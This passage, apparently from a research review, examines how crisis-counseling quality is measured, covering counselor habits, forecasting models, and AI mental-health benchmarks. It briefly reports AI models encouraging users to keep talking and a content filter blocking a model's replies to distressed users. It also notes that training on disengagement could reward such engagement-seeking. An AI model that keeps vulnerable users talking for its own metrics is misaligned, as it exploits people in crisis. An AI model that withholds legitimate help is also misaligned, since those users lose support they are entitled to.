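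Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly a habit was related to an outcome with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of counselors. Tau is the share of pairs in which the counselor with more of the habit had the better outcome, minus the share in which that counselor had the worse one. They calculated it first without corrections, then with separate halves, and finally with separate halves and only within shared shifts.

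Conversations that reached closure averaged 28.4 messages and the others 20.0, partly because a conversation that breaks off early is short by definition. Most of the relationship between length and closure disappeared when the two were measured in different conversations, and what remained within shifts was not statistically significant.

Positive tone also no longer appeared to have an effect. Counselors wrote more positively in conversations that went well, but this was largely because of the texters and circumstances they met. A service that assigned more conversations to cheerful counselors shouldn't expect better ratings or more closure.

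After both corrections, counselors still got better ratings if they tended to write longer messages and to share more words with the texter's previous message. The 2016 study also found that successful counselors wrote longer messages, but it found that they repeated less of the texter's wording. The two studies asked texters different questions, which may explain part of the conflict. The later result is probably more reliable, at least for ratings, because the 2016 study compared only 80 counselors and didn't separate behavior from outcomes.

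The corrections may also have hidden some real effects. A typical counselor has 40 conversations in the half used for outcomes, and only 29% of those have ratings, which leaves about 12. With so few ratings, the measured rate for a counselor whose true rate is 87% would often be off by 10 percentage points, and the comparison within shifts uses even less data per shift. This noise pulls correlations toward zero, so we can't conclude that tone has no effect on ratings. The results for message length and echoing are more convincing because they appeared despite the same noise.

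### Choosing counselors by their habits

The researchers then tested whether these habits could identify good counselors in advance. Using each counselor's habits from their first 40 conversations, a model predicted which of two counselors who later worked the same shift would have the higher share of good outcomes during that shift. The researchers trained the model on half of the counselors and tested it on the other half. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

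| Information about the first 40 conversations | Accuracy for ratings | Accuracy for closure |
|---|---|---|
| The counselor's habits | 56.6% | 50.8% |
| The counselor's past results for the same outcome | 53.1% | 51.6% |

An accuracy of 56.6% is low, but even perfect knowledge of the counselors wouldn't bring it close to 100%. Suppose one counselor satisfies 92% of texters and another satisfies 82%, and each receives three ratings on a shift. When their results differ, the better counselor has the higher satisfaction rate only about 74% of the time.

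A counselor's habits predict future ratings better than past ratings do, probably because few texters give ratings, whereas habits such as message length can be measured in every conversation. Closure is known for every conversation, and a counselor's past closure record predicted future closure slightly more accurately than habits did.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated a new way of allocating conversations. They ranked the counselors on each shift by the model's predictions and supposed that the top quarter had taken every conversation. They estimated the result by the share of good ratings these counselors received on that shift. This share was higher than the actual overall share in 74% of the 55 shifts with enough ratings. For closure, choosing counselors by their habits produced no significant gain, but choosing them by past closure rates produced a significant one when the top half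 or top three-quarters took every conversation.

The top quarter of counselors would have to take about four times as many conversations, and the simulation assumes they would handle them as well as they do now. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the extra work could harm the counselors and describe the simulation as a check on whether a real experiment would be worthwhile.

*Effect of Matching Therapists to Patients vs Assignment as Usual* (2021), a randomized trial in psychotherapy, found that patients improved more when researchers matched them to therapists by the therapists' strengths. According to *Therapist-Level Moderators of Patient-Therapist Match Effectiveness in Community Psychotherapy*, the researchers based each match on the therapist's record with the patient's most serious problems. Therapists had better results with matched patients than with patients assigned as usual,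 a medium to large difference (0.50 to 0.75 standard deviations).

Unlike the simulation, the trial matched people on past results rather than habits of speech, and it didn't just send everyone to the best therapists. Its result suggests that a therapist's effect depends partly on the patient, whereas the allocation effect averages over all texters. Crisis counselors may specialize less than therapists. In *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations*, successful counselors did better with every kind of problem, and less successful ones usually didn't excel at any particular one.

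Matching clients to therapists by past performance doesn't always improve outcomes. *Using Machine Learning to Match Clients and Therapy Providers* (2025) compared two matching algorithms without randomization. About 70% of clients recovered or reliably improved in anxiety when the algorithm considered therapists' past performance and cost, compared with 72% under the other algorithm. The total cost of care was 20% lower under the first algorithm, though, because clients needed about two fewer sessions.

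### How random the assignment was

The comparison within shifts works only if counselors don't choose their texters. But the 2016 study, which used data from 2013 and 2014, describes an available counselor picking a texter from the queue. *Using Data to Help People in Distress Get Help Faster*, in the Chronicle of Philanthropy, also reports that counselors originally read the waiting messages and decided by instinct who needed help most.

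Zhang and colleagues based their description of random assignment partly on conversations with the service's staff and engineers. Nguyen and colleagues also describe random assignment in *Adapting from Downturns*, which uses data from 2015 to 2020. The simplest explanation is that the service changed its system after the 2016 study's data ended. Any conversations from before the change would reflect counselors' choices, and comparing counselors within shifts wouldn't correct for that.

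The automatic system isn't completely random either. According to Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, software moves texters at imminent risk of suicide to the top of the queue. It originally searched messages for 50 words such as "die", but machine learning later replaced the list. By the end of 2017, according to Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis*, the system could connect a texter who reported an overdose to a counselor within 20 seconds.

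Putting urgent texters first is a problem if some counselors are more often free when those texters arrive, but not in itself, because each texter could still go to any free counselor. Experienced counselors can handle several conversations at once, so they may be available at busy moments when others are not. They could then receive more high-risk texters than other counselors on the same shift.

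The study also defines a shift broadly, as a six-hour block on one day of the week over three months, such as every Wednesday from midnight to 6 AM between January and March 2017. This combines about 13 nights, and it groups counselors who worked from midnight to 2 AM with others who worked from 4 to 6 AM, even though Crisis Text Line reports that the largest influx of texters at imminent risk comes between midnight and 4 AM. Narrower shifts would make the texters more similar but leave fewer counselors to compare.

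Splitting a counselor's conversations into odd-numbered and even-numbered halves also works less well when the counselor handles several at once, because the halves are not entirely independent. If the 11th and 12th conversations overlap, an emergency in one may slow the counselor's replies in the other. The prediction test largely avoids this problem because it uses earlier conversations to predict later ones.

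These problems make the results less certain, but they don't obviously explain them. They would do so only if counselors who write long messages received easier texters than other counselors on the same shift. The most likely departure from random assignment is that experienced counselors receive more high-risk texters, which could just as well make the counselors who write long messages look worse.

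The shift problem also affects the evidence that some counselors are better than others. Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 between the two halves of counselors' early conversations, but it doesn't take shifts into account. In the invented example, J would look better than K in both halves despite being no more skilled. However, closure varies only modestly over the day. If other outcomes do too, working hours probably explain only a small part of the correlation.

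### Why a good habit may not be worth teaching

Even if the allocation effect of long messages is real, it doesn't show that counselors should write longer messages. When the service replaces one counselor with another, the texter gets all of the new counselor's traits, including experience, patience and judgment. Telling a counselor to write more changes only the length of the messages.

Suppose careful counselors average 25 words per message and help 90% of texters, while hurried counselors average 15 words and help 80%. Moving a conversation from a hurried counselor to a careful one raises the chance of success from 80% to 90%. But making the hurried counselor write 25 words per message may just add ten words of padding and leave the chance at 80%. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that message length may only be a proxy for something harder to measure, such as eloquence.

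An analysis can also miss a real effect. If counselors use a positive tone only with texters who benefit from it, the tone helps those texters, but the counselors' average tone may have no allocation effect. This is the responsiveness problem again, and neither correction solves it.

*Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*, a Dutch study of training in motivational interviewing, shows that counselors can adopt a behavior without getting the expected result. It compared chats by the same counselors before and after about seven hours of workshops. After the training, 93% of their responses were consistent with the method, but less than half of the visitors' talk about change was in favor of changing, far below the study's benchmark of 78%. Visitors' urge to commit suicide fell by about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale in chats both before and after the training.

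The researchers concluded that the counselors had learned the techniques but not how to use them strategically. But the counselors' usual method may already have been just as good, or one conversation may not be able to achieve more. The study wasn't randomized, and only a small share of visitors answered the questionnaire at the end of the chat. A randomized trial of the suicide intervention course for phone counselors showed that training can work. But a course teaches much more than one measurable habit, so its success doesn't show which part helped.

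### The effect of particular words

To learn what counselors should write, researchers need to treat the text as the cause. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, describes two ways to do this. Researchers can search a large collection of texts for features that affect an outcome, or choose a property in advance, such as an appeal to civic duty, and measure its effect. The review credits the crisis counseling study with discovering tendencies "that lead to positive mental health counseling sessions". That wording is too strong if it means that a counselor who copied these tendencies would have better sessions.

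A message has many properties at once. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) gives the example of posts that contain both false claims and inflammatory language. If the two usually occur together, a simple estimate of the harm done by false claims will include some of the harm done by inflammatory language. The paper therefore defines the isolated effect of a property as its effect averaged over all possible variations of the rest of the text, and mentions therapists' rapport-building language as a case where this would be useful. For a sentence such as "that took courage", the isolated effect would be its average effect across everything the counselor might have written around it.

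Conversations are harder to analyze than posts because the texter helps to write them. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) explains why even a randomized experiment may not solve this problem. In its hypothetical experiment, researchers randomly assign people to a polite or a rude chatbot and then ask about their attitudes to democratic institutions. A therapist who gets the rude chatbot calms it down, whereas an internet troll insults it and the exchange escalates. Although both were assigned the rude chatbot, only the troll had a rude conversation, and whatever makes someone a troll may also affect their attitudes.

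The experiment can therefore measure the effect of getting the rude chatbot, but measuring the effect of rudeness itself requires further assumptions. The same applies to emotional support. If a company randomly gave some users a warmer AI system and they felt better afterwards, it would know that the system helped, but not whether the warm wording was responsible, because the system might also have asked different questions or drawn longer answers from users. Comparing the warmest conversations with the coldest would be even less reliable, because friendly users bring out warm replies.

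Fresh and Shin distinguish these effects from the effect of a single message, which is the difference in outcome between two possible messages after the same history. A supervisor needs the single-message effect to judge whether a counselor should have asked a question or offered comfort. The allocation effect is closer to the effect of replacing one chatbot with another.

Long conversations almost never share the same history, so researchers would have to group similar ones and, ideally, choose the next message at random within each group. The 2016 study grouped situations by comparing replies to near-identical openings, but the counselors chose their own replies. Grouping is harder later in a conversation because two texters can send the same message after very different exchanges.

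## Forecasting models that find the turns where conversations change course

A forecaster is a model that reads an unfinished conversation and estimates, after each message, how likely a given outcome is. If the estimate changes sharply around a reply, the conversation may have changed course there. This gives researchers an indirect way to compare replies when no two conversations share the same history.

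Most research on forecasting models concerns online arguments, where the models predict whether a conversation will end in a personal attack. In *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025) compared 13 models, and the best predicted correctly for 71% of conversations. Half of the conversations ended in an attack, so guessing would give 50%.

### From one outcome to an estimate after every message

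For *Hanging in the Balance*, Nguyen and colleagues trained a forecaster on 5,000 Crisis Text Line conversations. The texter disengaged in half of them and later rated the counselor as helpful in the other half. The researchers paired conversations of equal length so that the model couldn't learn to predict disengagement just because a conversation was short. They also cut the last three messages of each conversation, which often reveal how it ended.

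Each training conversation had one label, "disengaged" or "helpful", and nobody marked which messages mattered. The model learned from these labels how conversations that end in disengagement differ from helpful ones. The researchers then gave it new conversations one message at a time and recorded its estimate of the outcome after each message.

The forecaster was right for 73% of conversations, compared with 50% for guessing. In the usual test, a forecaster predicts the event if its estimate crosses a threshold at any point before the end. The 73% therefore measures accuracy over whole conversations, not after any particular message. Privacy rules kept the data on internal servers and limited the researchers to small models, so current models might do better.

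### Measuring how much the next reply matters

Nguyen and colleagues call a moment pivotal if the expected outcome depends heavily on what the counselor writes next. They borrowed the idea from economists' work on suspense. A chess position is suspenseful if some likely next moves would probably win the game and others would probably lose it.

To measure how pivotal a moment is, they trained a second model on 10,000 conversations to write replies like a counselor's. After each message from the texter, this model wrote ten possible replies, and the forecaster estimated the chance of disengagement after each one. The measure is the variance of the ten estimates.

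An invented example with four replies instead of ten shows the calculation:

| | Chance of disengagement after each possible reply | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moment 1 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.065 |
| Moment 2 | 0.48, 0.50, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |

In moment 1, the estimates differ from the mean by 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. Their squares are 0.09, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.09, which average 0.065. The texter is equally likely to disengage at both moments, but the forecast depends on the reply only in moment 1.

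The researchers also tried a simpler measure, which they called range, of how much the ten replies differ from each other in meaning. But replies can differ a lot without affecting the outcome. For example, people can answer "What is your name?" in thousands of ways, but their answer rarely changes how the conversation turns out.

Pivotal moments often came after the texter asked for advice, disclosed something significant or seemed unsure how to go on ("I don't know what to do right now"). Background information ("I've been feeling depressed for about 2 years") and thanks usually led to non-pivotal moments. Some expressions of despair late in a conversation, such as "I already tried everything, okay?", also led to non-pivotal moments, so the measure does not capture severity.

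### Whether the moments are really pivotal

No one can observe what would have happened after a different reply, so Nguyen and colleagues tested their measure indirectly. They took 1,000 conversations not used in training and compared the most pivotal tenth of moments with the least pivotal tenth.

Counselors took an average of 102.0 seconds to reply at the most pivotal moments and 94.5 seconds at the least pivotal ones. Their replies were about equally long, so extra typing doesn't explain the difference. This suggests that counselors notice something at these moments too, although they may also have needed more time to read long disclosures. The range measure, however, showed no significant difference in response times.

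In another test, one of the researchers saw the most and least pivotal moments from each of 20 conversations and judged which was more pivotal. The researcher agreed with the measure in 16 cases. Someone guessing would do that well less than 1% of the time. However, the test used only one judge and only the extremes of each conversation.

To study the replies counselors actually sent, the researchers compared the forecast before each reply with the forecast after the texter's next message. At pivotal moments, the forecast improved more often in conversations that ended well than in those where the texter disengaged. The more pivotal the moment, the more the forecast improved in successful conversations and worsened in unsuccessful ones.

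Any accurate forecaster would produce this pattern, whatever the reason for the changes, so we can't conclude from it that counselors win or lose texters at these moments. Suppose the chance of disengagement is 0.5 in 100 conversations. After the next exchange, it falls to 0.3 in 50 of them and rises to 0.7 in the other 50. If these forecasts are accurate, 35 of the first 50 will end well, and 15 of the second 50. Among the 50 successes, the forecast improved by 0.2 in 35 cases and worsened by 0.2 in 15, an average improvement of 0.08. Among the 50 failures, it worsened by 0.08 on average. If the forecasts had moved by only 0.02, both averages would be 0.0008.

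Forecasts therefore tend to move toward the actual outcome, especially where they vary most. This would happen even if all the new information in the exchange came from the texter. The result is good evidence that the forecaster gains real information at pivotal moments, but it doesn't show that the replies changed the outcome. Nguyen and colleagues also say that their analysis doesn't establish causation and that controlled experiments are needed.

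### Downturns

In *Adapting from Downturns*, the 2026 study of how counselors develop, Nguyen and colleagues used the same kind of forecaster to find where conversations went wrong. In conversations that ended badly, they looked for the reply around which the estimated chance of disengagement rose most, and called this moment the downturn.

An LLM judge read the last six turns of each conversation and scored the ending from 1, where the texter withdraws, to 5, where the texter clearly feels supported and reaches closure. Endings that scored 1 or 2 counted as bad. Of the conversations in which the counselor's messages indicated disengagement, 94% scored 3 or lower, compared with 48% in the study's main dataset. One researcher read 50 pairs of conversations whose scores differed by at least two points and picked the higher-scored ending as better in 47. The judge therefore seems to recognize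 a good ending, though a polite goodbye could mislead it.

Every conversation that ended badly has a downturn by definition, because the forecast has to rise more at some point than at others. The method would pick out one of the counselor's replies even if the conversation ended because the texter's phone battery died. The rise also includes the effect of the texter's next message, so a downturn is a place to look for a mistake but doesn't prove that the counselor made one.

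Texters' messages just before downturns were more likely than others to contain phrases such as "want to die", "need help please" and "lot of anxiety". The most distinctive phrase was "my name is", which suggests that many downturns happen soon after the conversation starts.

### Predicting which counselors will improve

The researchers wanted to know whether they could predict from early conversations which counselors would improve. The two halves of counselors' early records correlated at 0.45, which had already suggested that ending scores reflect something lasting about the counselor.

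The researchers measured how much each counselor improved between their first and latest 50 conversations. They then paired counselors from the quarter who improved most with counselors from the quarter who improved least, matching them on early results. This left 1,488 counselors and 148,800 conversations.

For each early downturn, the researchers found a later moment when the same counselor received similar messages. A language model summarized how the counselor's replies had changed, and a second model used the summary to judge whether the counselor had improved. The researchers trained the first model to write summaries that made the second model's judgments more accurate. Given both early and late conversations, the method was right for 65.1% of counselors.

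To predict improvement in advance, they applied the method to the first 50 conversations alone, comparing each downturn with a similar moment soon afterwards. The table compares the results with those of simpler methods:

| Information from the first 50 conversations | Accuracy in predicting later improvement |
|---|---|
| How the counselor's replies changed after downturns | 61.9% |
| The counselor's replies at downturns | 60.3% |
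| The counselor's messages in conversations that ended badly | 57.5% |
| The counselor's messages in all conversations | 56.9% |
| The average ending score | 56.7% |
| The time taken to complete 50 conversations | 47.0% |

These differences are small. The test group had about 300 counselors, so the gap between 61.9% and 60.3% is about five people and could easily be chance. Early ending scores alone gave 56.7%, even though the researchers had paired counselors to make those scores similar, so reading the transcripts added little unless the method focused on downturns.

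Before the researchers trained the summaries, the method also detected past improvement more accurately from downturns (59.2%) than from random moments in the same kind of conversation (55.7%). The study provides modest evidence that downturns reveal more about a counselor than other moments do, but the predictions are too inaccurate to use for deciding who needs extra training.

For example, one counselor who improved had first responded to a suicidal texter by praising their openness and asking for their name. Later, in a similar situation, the counselor offered support and asked what had happened recently. A counselor who did not improve began suggesting journaling to people who felt hopeless.

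### Choosing which replies to examine

An organization that evaluates helpers could use forecasts to decide which replies to read. Conversations in the 2026 study averaged 28 messages, so counselors wrote about 14. If reviewers read only the replies at the most pivotal 10% of moments, they would read one or two per conversation.

Evidence from other kinds of conversation also suggests that few turns matter. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate every turn in failed conversations and failed tasks by AI agents. Across five datasets, including customer support and persuasion, the models rated only 4.7% to 11.3% of turns as highly relevant to the failure. On average, the first of these came 59% to 84% of the way through. The models knew how each conversation had ended, so hindsight may have influenced their ratings, and none of the datasets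 involved emotional support. Introductions are important in crisis conversations, so the turns that matter may come earlier there.

Baidya and colleagues also trained a model to find important turns using only final outcomes. It gives each turn a risk score and a weight, then predicts the outcome from the weighted sum, so it must put the most weight on informative turns to predict well. Adding this information to an ordinary forecaster raised its best accuracy from 69.5% to 81.3% for customer support conversations, but only from 64.7% to 67.6% for persuasion.

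Reviewers should also read the less pivotal replies. One of the least pivotal messages in the Crisis Text Line data was "I've been planning to do this for at least a week", which may well refer to suicide. Trained counselors probably respond to such a message in similar ways, so the simulated replies lead to similar forecasts. A helper who responds differently could still give a dangerous answer.

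### Crediting a reply with the change in forecast

An evaluator could also use forecasts to score the helper's actual reply, by comparing the forecast after it with the average forecast after the simulated replies. In moment 1 of the example, the average chance of disengagement is 0.5, so a reply that brings it to 0.2 scores +0.3 and one that brings it to 0.8 scores -0.3. In moment 2, every reply scores between -0.02 and +0.02.

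Pivotal turns therefore count for more without any extra weighting. This credit estimates *D*, the change in the expected outcome that one reply causes, with the simulated counselor as the reference helper. The estimate is good only if the forecaster has learned how replies affect outcomes, which it may not learn from records of ordinary conversations.

A reply should be scored by how much it changes the forecast, not by the forecast that follows it. Suppose one reply lowers the chance of disengagement from 0.8 to 0.6, and another raises it from 0.1 to 0.2. The second looks much better if only the forecast after the reply counts, although it made things worse. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in training AI systems for emotional support. If the reward is the user's state, a poor reply in an easy situation gets too much reward and a good reply in a hard one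 gets too little.

*MICA* rewards each reply for the immediate improvement in a simulated user's state plus the improvements that follow later. Counting later improvements matters for replies like the blunt question in the invented conversation B. This training raised one model's score on a test of emotional support from 68.9 to 84.2. The score reached 73.6 when each conversation received only a single overall reward.

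In *EIBench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) also credited each reply with the change in a simulated user's state. Their trained model scored +22.4 on a scale where zero means the user ends up no better or worse, but only −4.9 when they removed the credit for individual replies. These experiments show that turn-by-turn credit helps a model learn, but not that the credit goes to the right replies, because a language model judged the changes in state.

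Zhu and colleagues used the credit only for training and ranked models by the user's final state. Human services could likewise compare helpers by the actual outcome when it is known, and use the forecasts to find the replies that might explain it. A sum of forecast changes is a worse basis for comparing helpers because it can be no more accurate than the forecasts themselves.

### Forecasts that overreact to the moment

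To credit single replies, a forecaster must do more than correctly predict how the whole conversation will end. Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) point out in *Wait! There's a Way Out* that forecasters are usually trained on conversations cut just before the end. This makes them good at detecting immediate tension but less able to anticipate a recovery. The Crisis Text Line forecaster was trained in a similar way.

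A leading model for forecasting personal attacks in online arguments lowered its estimate of the risk after 61% of its alarms. The researchers also asked nine volunteers to read 84 conversations one comment at a time and raise an alarm if they expected an attack. In their second round, the volunteers raised false alarms in 15.6% of the conversations that stayed civil, compared with 36.2% for the model. But they also missed more attacks, so their overall accuracy was similar.

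Kim and colleagues then had the system simulate ten possible next comments before raising an alarm. If at least eight of them brought the estimate back below the threshold, the system waited. On a larger set of conversations, false alarms fell from 34.3% to 26.7% with no loss of accuracy, but the share of real attacks the system caught also fell, from 76.1% to 68.4%.

A forecasting model can also be wrong when it withdraws an alarm. In the comparison by Tran and colleagues, the most accurate model raised an alarm and later withdrew it in 15% of conversations. The withdrawal was correct in 8.4% of all conversations, but an attack followed in the other 6.6%. If evaluators credited a reply each time an alarm was withdrawn, they would often reward replies that hadn't prevented anything.

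If a crisis counselor's question leads the texter to describe something painful, the forecast may get worse for a few messages even though the conversation is going well. Evaluators could reduce this error by measuring the change over several turns, but that would make it harder to tell which reply caused the change. Expert labels offer little help in checking this, because clinicians who labeled single turns in a test of crisis support agreed barely more than would be expected by chance.

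### Using a forecaster on AI helpers

Disengagement is a narrow outcome by which to measure any helper. The Crisis Text Line forecaster was trained to distinguish texters who left early from those who stayed and called the counselor helpful. Its training data left out people who reached a polite ending and felt no better, so it would probably predict a good outcome for the invented conversation A.

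Another risk with AI systems is rewarding replies that keep people talking. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI models with human supporters, using language models to score their behavior. All eight scored higher than the humans on encouraging users to stay engaged. A company that trained its system to reduce disengagement could increase this behavior without helping anyone.

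The comparison also suggests that a forecaster trained on human counselors' conversations may misjudge AI replies. All eight models scored higher on empathy, validation and agreement with the user. *HEART* similarly found that models relied mostly on reassurance, acknowledgment and encouragement. If warm, fluent messages in the training data came mainly from skilled counselors, a forecaster could treat them as a sign that the conversation will go well. That sign would be unreliable for AI systems, which write this way in nearly every conversation, including those that fail.

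The models also adapted differently from humans as conversations went on. The pattern of validation differed significantly from the human one in four of the eight models when users' disclosures became more personal, and in seven when users moved back to less personal topics. In one conversation, GPT-4.1 gave practical encouragement when a user mentioned a tight budget, but after a more emotional exchange it responded to the same topic with reassurance. A forecaster trained only on conversations with human counselors would have few examples of such sequences to learn from.

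Some messages also mean something different when the helper is an AI. One group of downturns in the 2026 study followed questions such as "are you real". A volunteer can truthfully answer yes, but an AI system can't claim to be a person, and conversations with volunteers don't show how texters would react to its answer. Before using forecasts to grade an AI system, evaluators would therefore need to collect outcomes from people who had talked to that system and check the forecasts against those outcomes.

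## AI evaluations that score written conversations with expert rubrics

A company has no user outcomes to measure before it releases an AI system, so it usually compares the system's replies with what experts think a good reply contains. In a common design, mental health professionals write the help-seeker's messages, an AI model answers them, and an LLM judge scores the answers with a rubric. Every model receives the same messages, which makes the scores easy to compare across models.

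AI companies rely on such tests. OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 simulated conversations about medicine in general. The model has to give the best possible response to the user's last message, according to HLTH's *OpenAI Launches HealthBench to Evaluate Healthcare AI Safety* (2025). *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) compared 20 models on the 610 HealthBench conversations that concern mental health. It describes HealthBench as one of the mental health tests that developers use most, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all included it in their reports on new models. *CounselBench*, which 100 mental health professionals helped develop, contains 2,000 evaluations by human experts, but these too grade answers to patients' questions.

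### How DistressBench works

*DistressBench*, which researchers at the data company Scale AI published in October 2026, tests how 25 AI models respond to people at risk of suicide or self-harm. Licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations. The user sends one message in 299 of them and three in nearly all of the other 419.

Each conversation has its own rubric of 6 to 20 criteria, which a reply either meets or doesn't. One criterion might be that the reply gives the number of the 988 crisis line. Each criterion is weighted from 1 to 20 by its importance in that conversation. A language model drafted most of the rubrics from the clinicians' notes, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 of their own.

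Three LLM judges decide whether a reply meets each criterion, and the majority wins. The score for a conversation is

score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

A model's overall score is its average over all conversations, with three runs of each. In longer conversations, the model writes every reply and the judges read the whole exchange, but they score only the last reply. The table shows an invented conversation with four criteria:

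| Criterion | Weight | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes that the person may be suicidal | 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the number of a crisis line | 18 | Yes | No | No |
| Suggests a way to get through the night | 10 | No | No | Yes |
| Makes no harmful suggestion | 7 | Yes | No | Yes |

The last reply meets criteria worth 15 + 10 + 7 = 32 of the 50 points, so the conversation scores 64%.

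To check the judges, three clinicians applied the rubrics to replies from 75 of the conversations. The judges agreed with individual clinicians at a kappa of 0.73, compared with 0.64 between clinicians. The judges can therefore apply the rubrics about as well as a clinician, but this doesn't show that the rubrics score the right things.

### High scores for restraint, lower scores for action

Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest, at 88.4%, and the median model scored 71.4%. The clinicians' own reference answers scored 98.7%, but they wrote them with the rubric in front of them, so the figure doesn't show how a human counselor would score. The leading model met every criterion in 40.4% of conversations, and the median model did so in 2.3%.

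The criteria fall into seven groups, or dimensions:

| Dimension | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids shaming or lecturing the user | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Makes no harmful suggestion | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Responds with compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognizes the distress and its type | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Gives suitable crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalates | 46.0% | 74.6% |
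| Says that it is no substitute for professional care | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Most models avoid harm but often leave out practical help, which a test that only looked for harmful replies wouldn't detect. A reply earns "De-escalation" points by offering steps that could reduce distress, so these points don't measure an outcome. The user's next message, if there is one, is the same whether the steps are good or bad.

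The clinicians agreed least on the recognition criteria, giving the same verdict on only 75.1% of them. Their instructions were unclear about whether a reply has to name the distress or can show recognition by acting on it. A rubric that requires naming the distress could reward a habit that doesn't help, because psychotherapy research found virtually no relation between outcomes and how often a therapist restates what a client feels.

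Among replies to the same conversation, longer ones also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.43 between length and score. Muse Spark 1.2 typically wrote 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model, and it fell from first to seventh place when the researchers adjusted for length. The adjustment may be too strong, because a safety plan takes up space. But someone in crisis may not read 747 words, and the scoring formula has no penalty for length.

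A model's average score can also rise without its replies getting better. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty last reply in 7.5% of attempts, apparently because of a content filter, and each of these attempts scored zero. The filter may have belonged to Anthropic or to the service the researchers used to access the model. It blocked 34.2% of attempts in which the user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. The newer Fable 5.1 scored higher overall (71.6%, compared with 69.4%) because it returned fewer empty replies. In the conversations that both versions answered, it scored slightly lower (72.6%, compared with 74.9%).

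### Missing a resource after recognizing a crisis

In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, its last reply missed at least one criterion about resources. The best model's rate was 15.9%.

A language model first read 200 of these conversations, and the researchers checked part of its work. In 94.5% of the conversations, the evaluated model encouraged the user at some point to contact a crisis line, a professional or someone they trusted, and in 82% it did so in its last reply. Most of the failures were therefore incomplete or generic advice, such as suggesting "a professional" when the clinician wanted a particular service.

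Some of these failures also depend on the scoring rule. In 21% of the longer conversations in this sample, the model had pointed the user to human help earlier but didn't do so again at the end.

### Scoring the last reply or any reply

Models scored 68.5% on the longer conversations and 74.2% on those with a single user message. The lower score could mean that models get worse as conversations go on, that the longer conversations are harder, or that their rubrics are stricter. Scoring only the last reply can't separate these explanations.

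The researchers scored the last reply because, in their view, users don't benefit from something a model did only in an earlier reply. This reasoning is weak for some criteria, since a phone number from the first reply is still on the screen at the end. The rule can also be too lenient, because a harmless last reply earns full marks for safety even if the one before it was dangerous. In the invented conversation, the model gets no credit for the crisis line and no penalty for its harmful suggestion.

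The alternative is to credit a criterion if any reply meets it. The researchers made an exception for harm, which every reply has to avoid. Under this rule, the invented conversation scores (15 + 18 + 10) ÷ 50 = 86%, compared with 64% when only the last reply is scored.

On 41 of the longer conversations, the judges agreed with the clinicians' majority at a kappa of 0.810 under the last-reply rule and 0.612 under the any-reply rule. The clinicians were instructed to grade the last reply and gave no credit for a phone number in an earlier one, so a rule that does give credit was bound to agree with them less. *DistressBench* acknowledges this and treats the comparison as a check that the judges followed the instructions. The comparison provides no evidence about which rule better reflects how much a conversation helps.

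The clinicians also rated individual replies for safety and said whether they would send them. The researchers withdrew these turn-by-turn ratings because kappa was only about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for sending.

Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree. On the criteria about lecturing, the clinicians gave the same verdict 85.9% of the time, yet kappa was only 0.21. They considered about 90% of those criteria met, and two raters who each say yes 90% of the time will agree 82% of the time by chance. The safety ratings may have had the same problem if the clinicians considered most replies safe. Either way, the safety ratings were no use for showing where a conversation went wrong.

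### Scoring every turn

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in early 2026, thousands of ChatGPT users protested that the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) set out to test this complaint in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, and they argue for scoring every turn of a conversation.

A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios with ten user messages each. In each scenario, the user discloses a problem (turns 1 to 3), presses for advice (4 and 5), becomes more attached or dependent (6 and 7), and then brings up a new stress before things settle (8 to 10). Each of three OpenAI models responded to every scenario five times, producing 2,100 replies in total. An LLM judge scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities, taking the earlier conversation into account.

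Average empathy scores hardly differed, at 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for the newer GPT-5-mini. Scores for crisis detection rose from 8.41 to 9.20, while those for the safety of the advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in caution for a loss of empathy. But the judge gave nearly everything a high score for empathy, so its scores may not reflect a difference that users could feel.

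The turn-by-turn scores are more informative. In one scenario, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress. GPT-4o averaged 3.6 for crisis detection at turns 2 and 3, when the teenager was disclosing the self-harm. The other eight turns averaged about 7.6, which raised its overall average to 6.76 and made its performance look mediocre but passable. GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8.

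Scoring only the last reply would probably have hidden the earlier, lower scores even more, because all the models usually scored 9 or 10 again by the end of a scenario. In the scenario about suicidal thoughts, GPT-4o caught up with GPT-5-mini only around turns 9 and 10, after the user had made the crisis completely explicit.

Easy turns can also inflate the average score for crisis detection. In several scenarios, every model started with a perfect 10 because the user had not yet shown any sign of a crisis. A long, harmless introduction would therefore raise the average of a model that later missed the danger.

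Averaging scores by phase can still hide individual failures. Across all scenarios, scores were highest in the disclosure phase and lowest in the deepening phase, yet GPT-4o failed the teenager during disclosure. In a scenario about a lonely retiree, GPT-4o's crisis detection score fell from 10 at the start to 4 at turn 8, during the phase when scores generally recovered. The phases are useful for designing a script that includes different kinds of pressure, but evaluators still need to look at the lowest-scoring turns.

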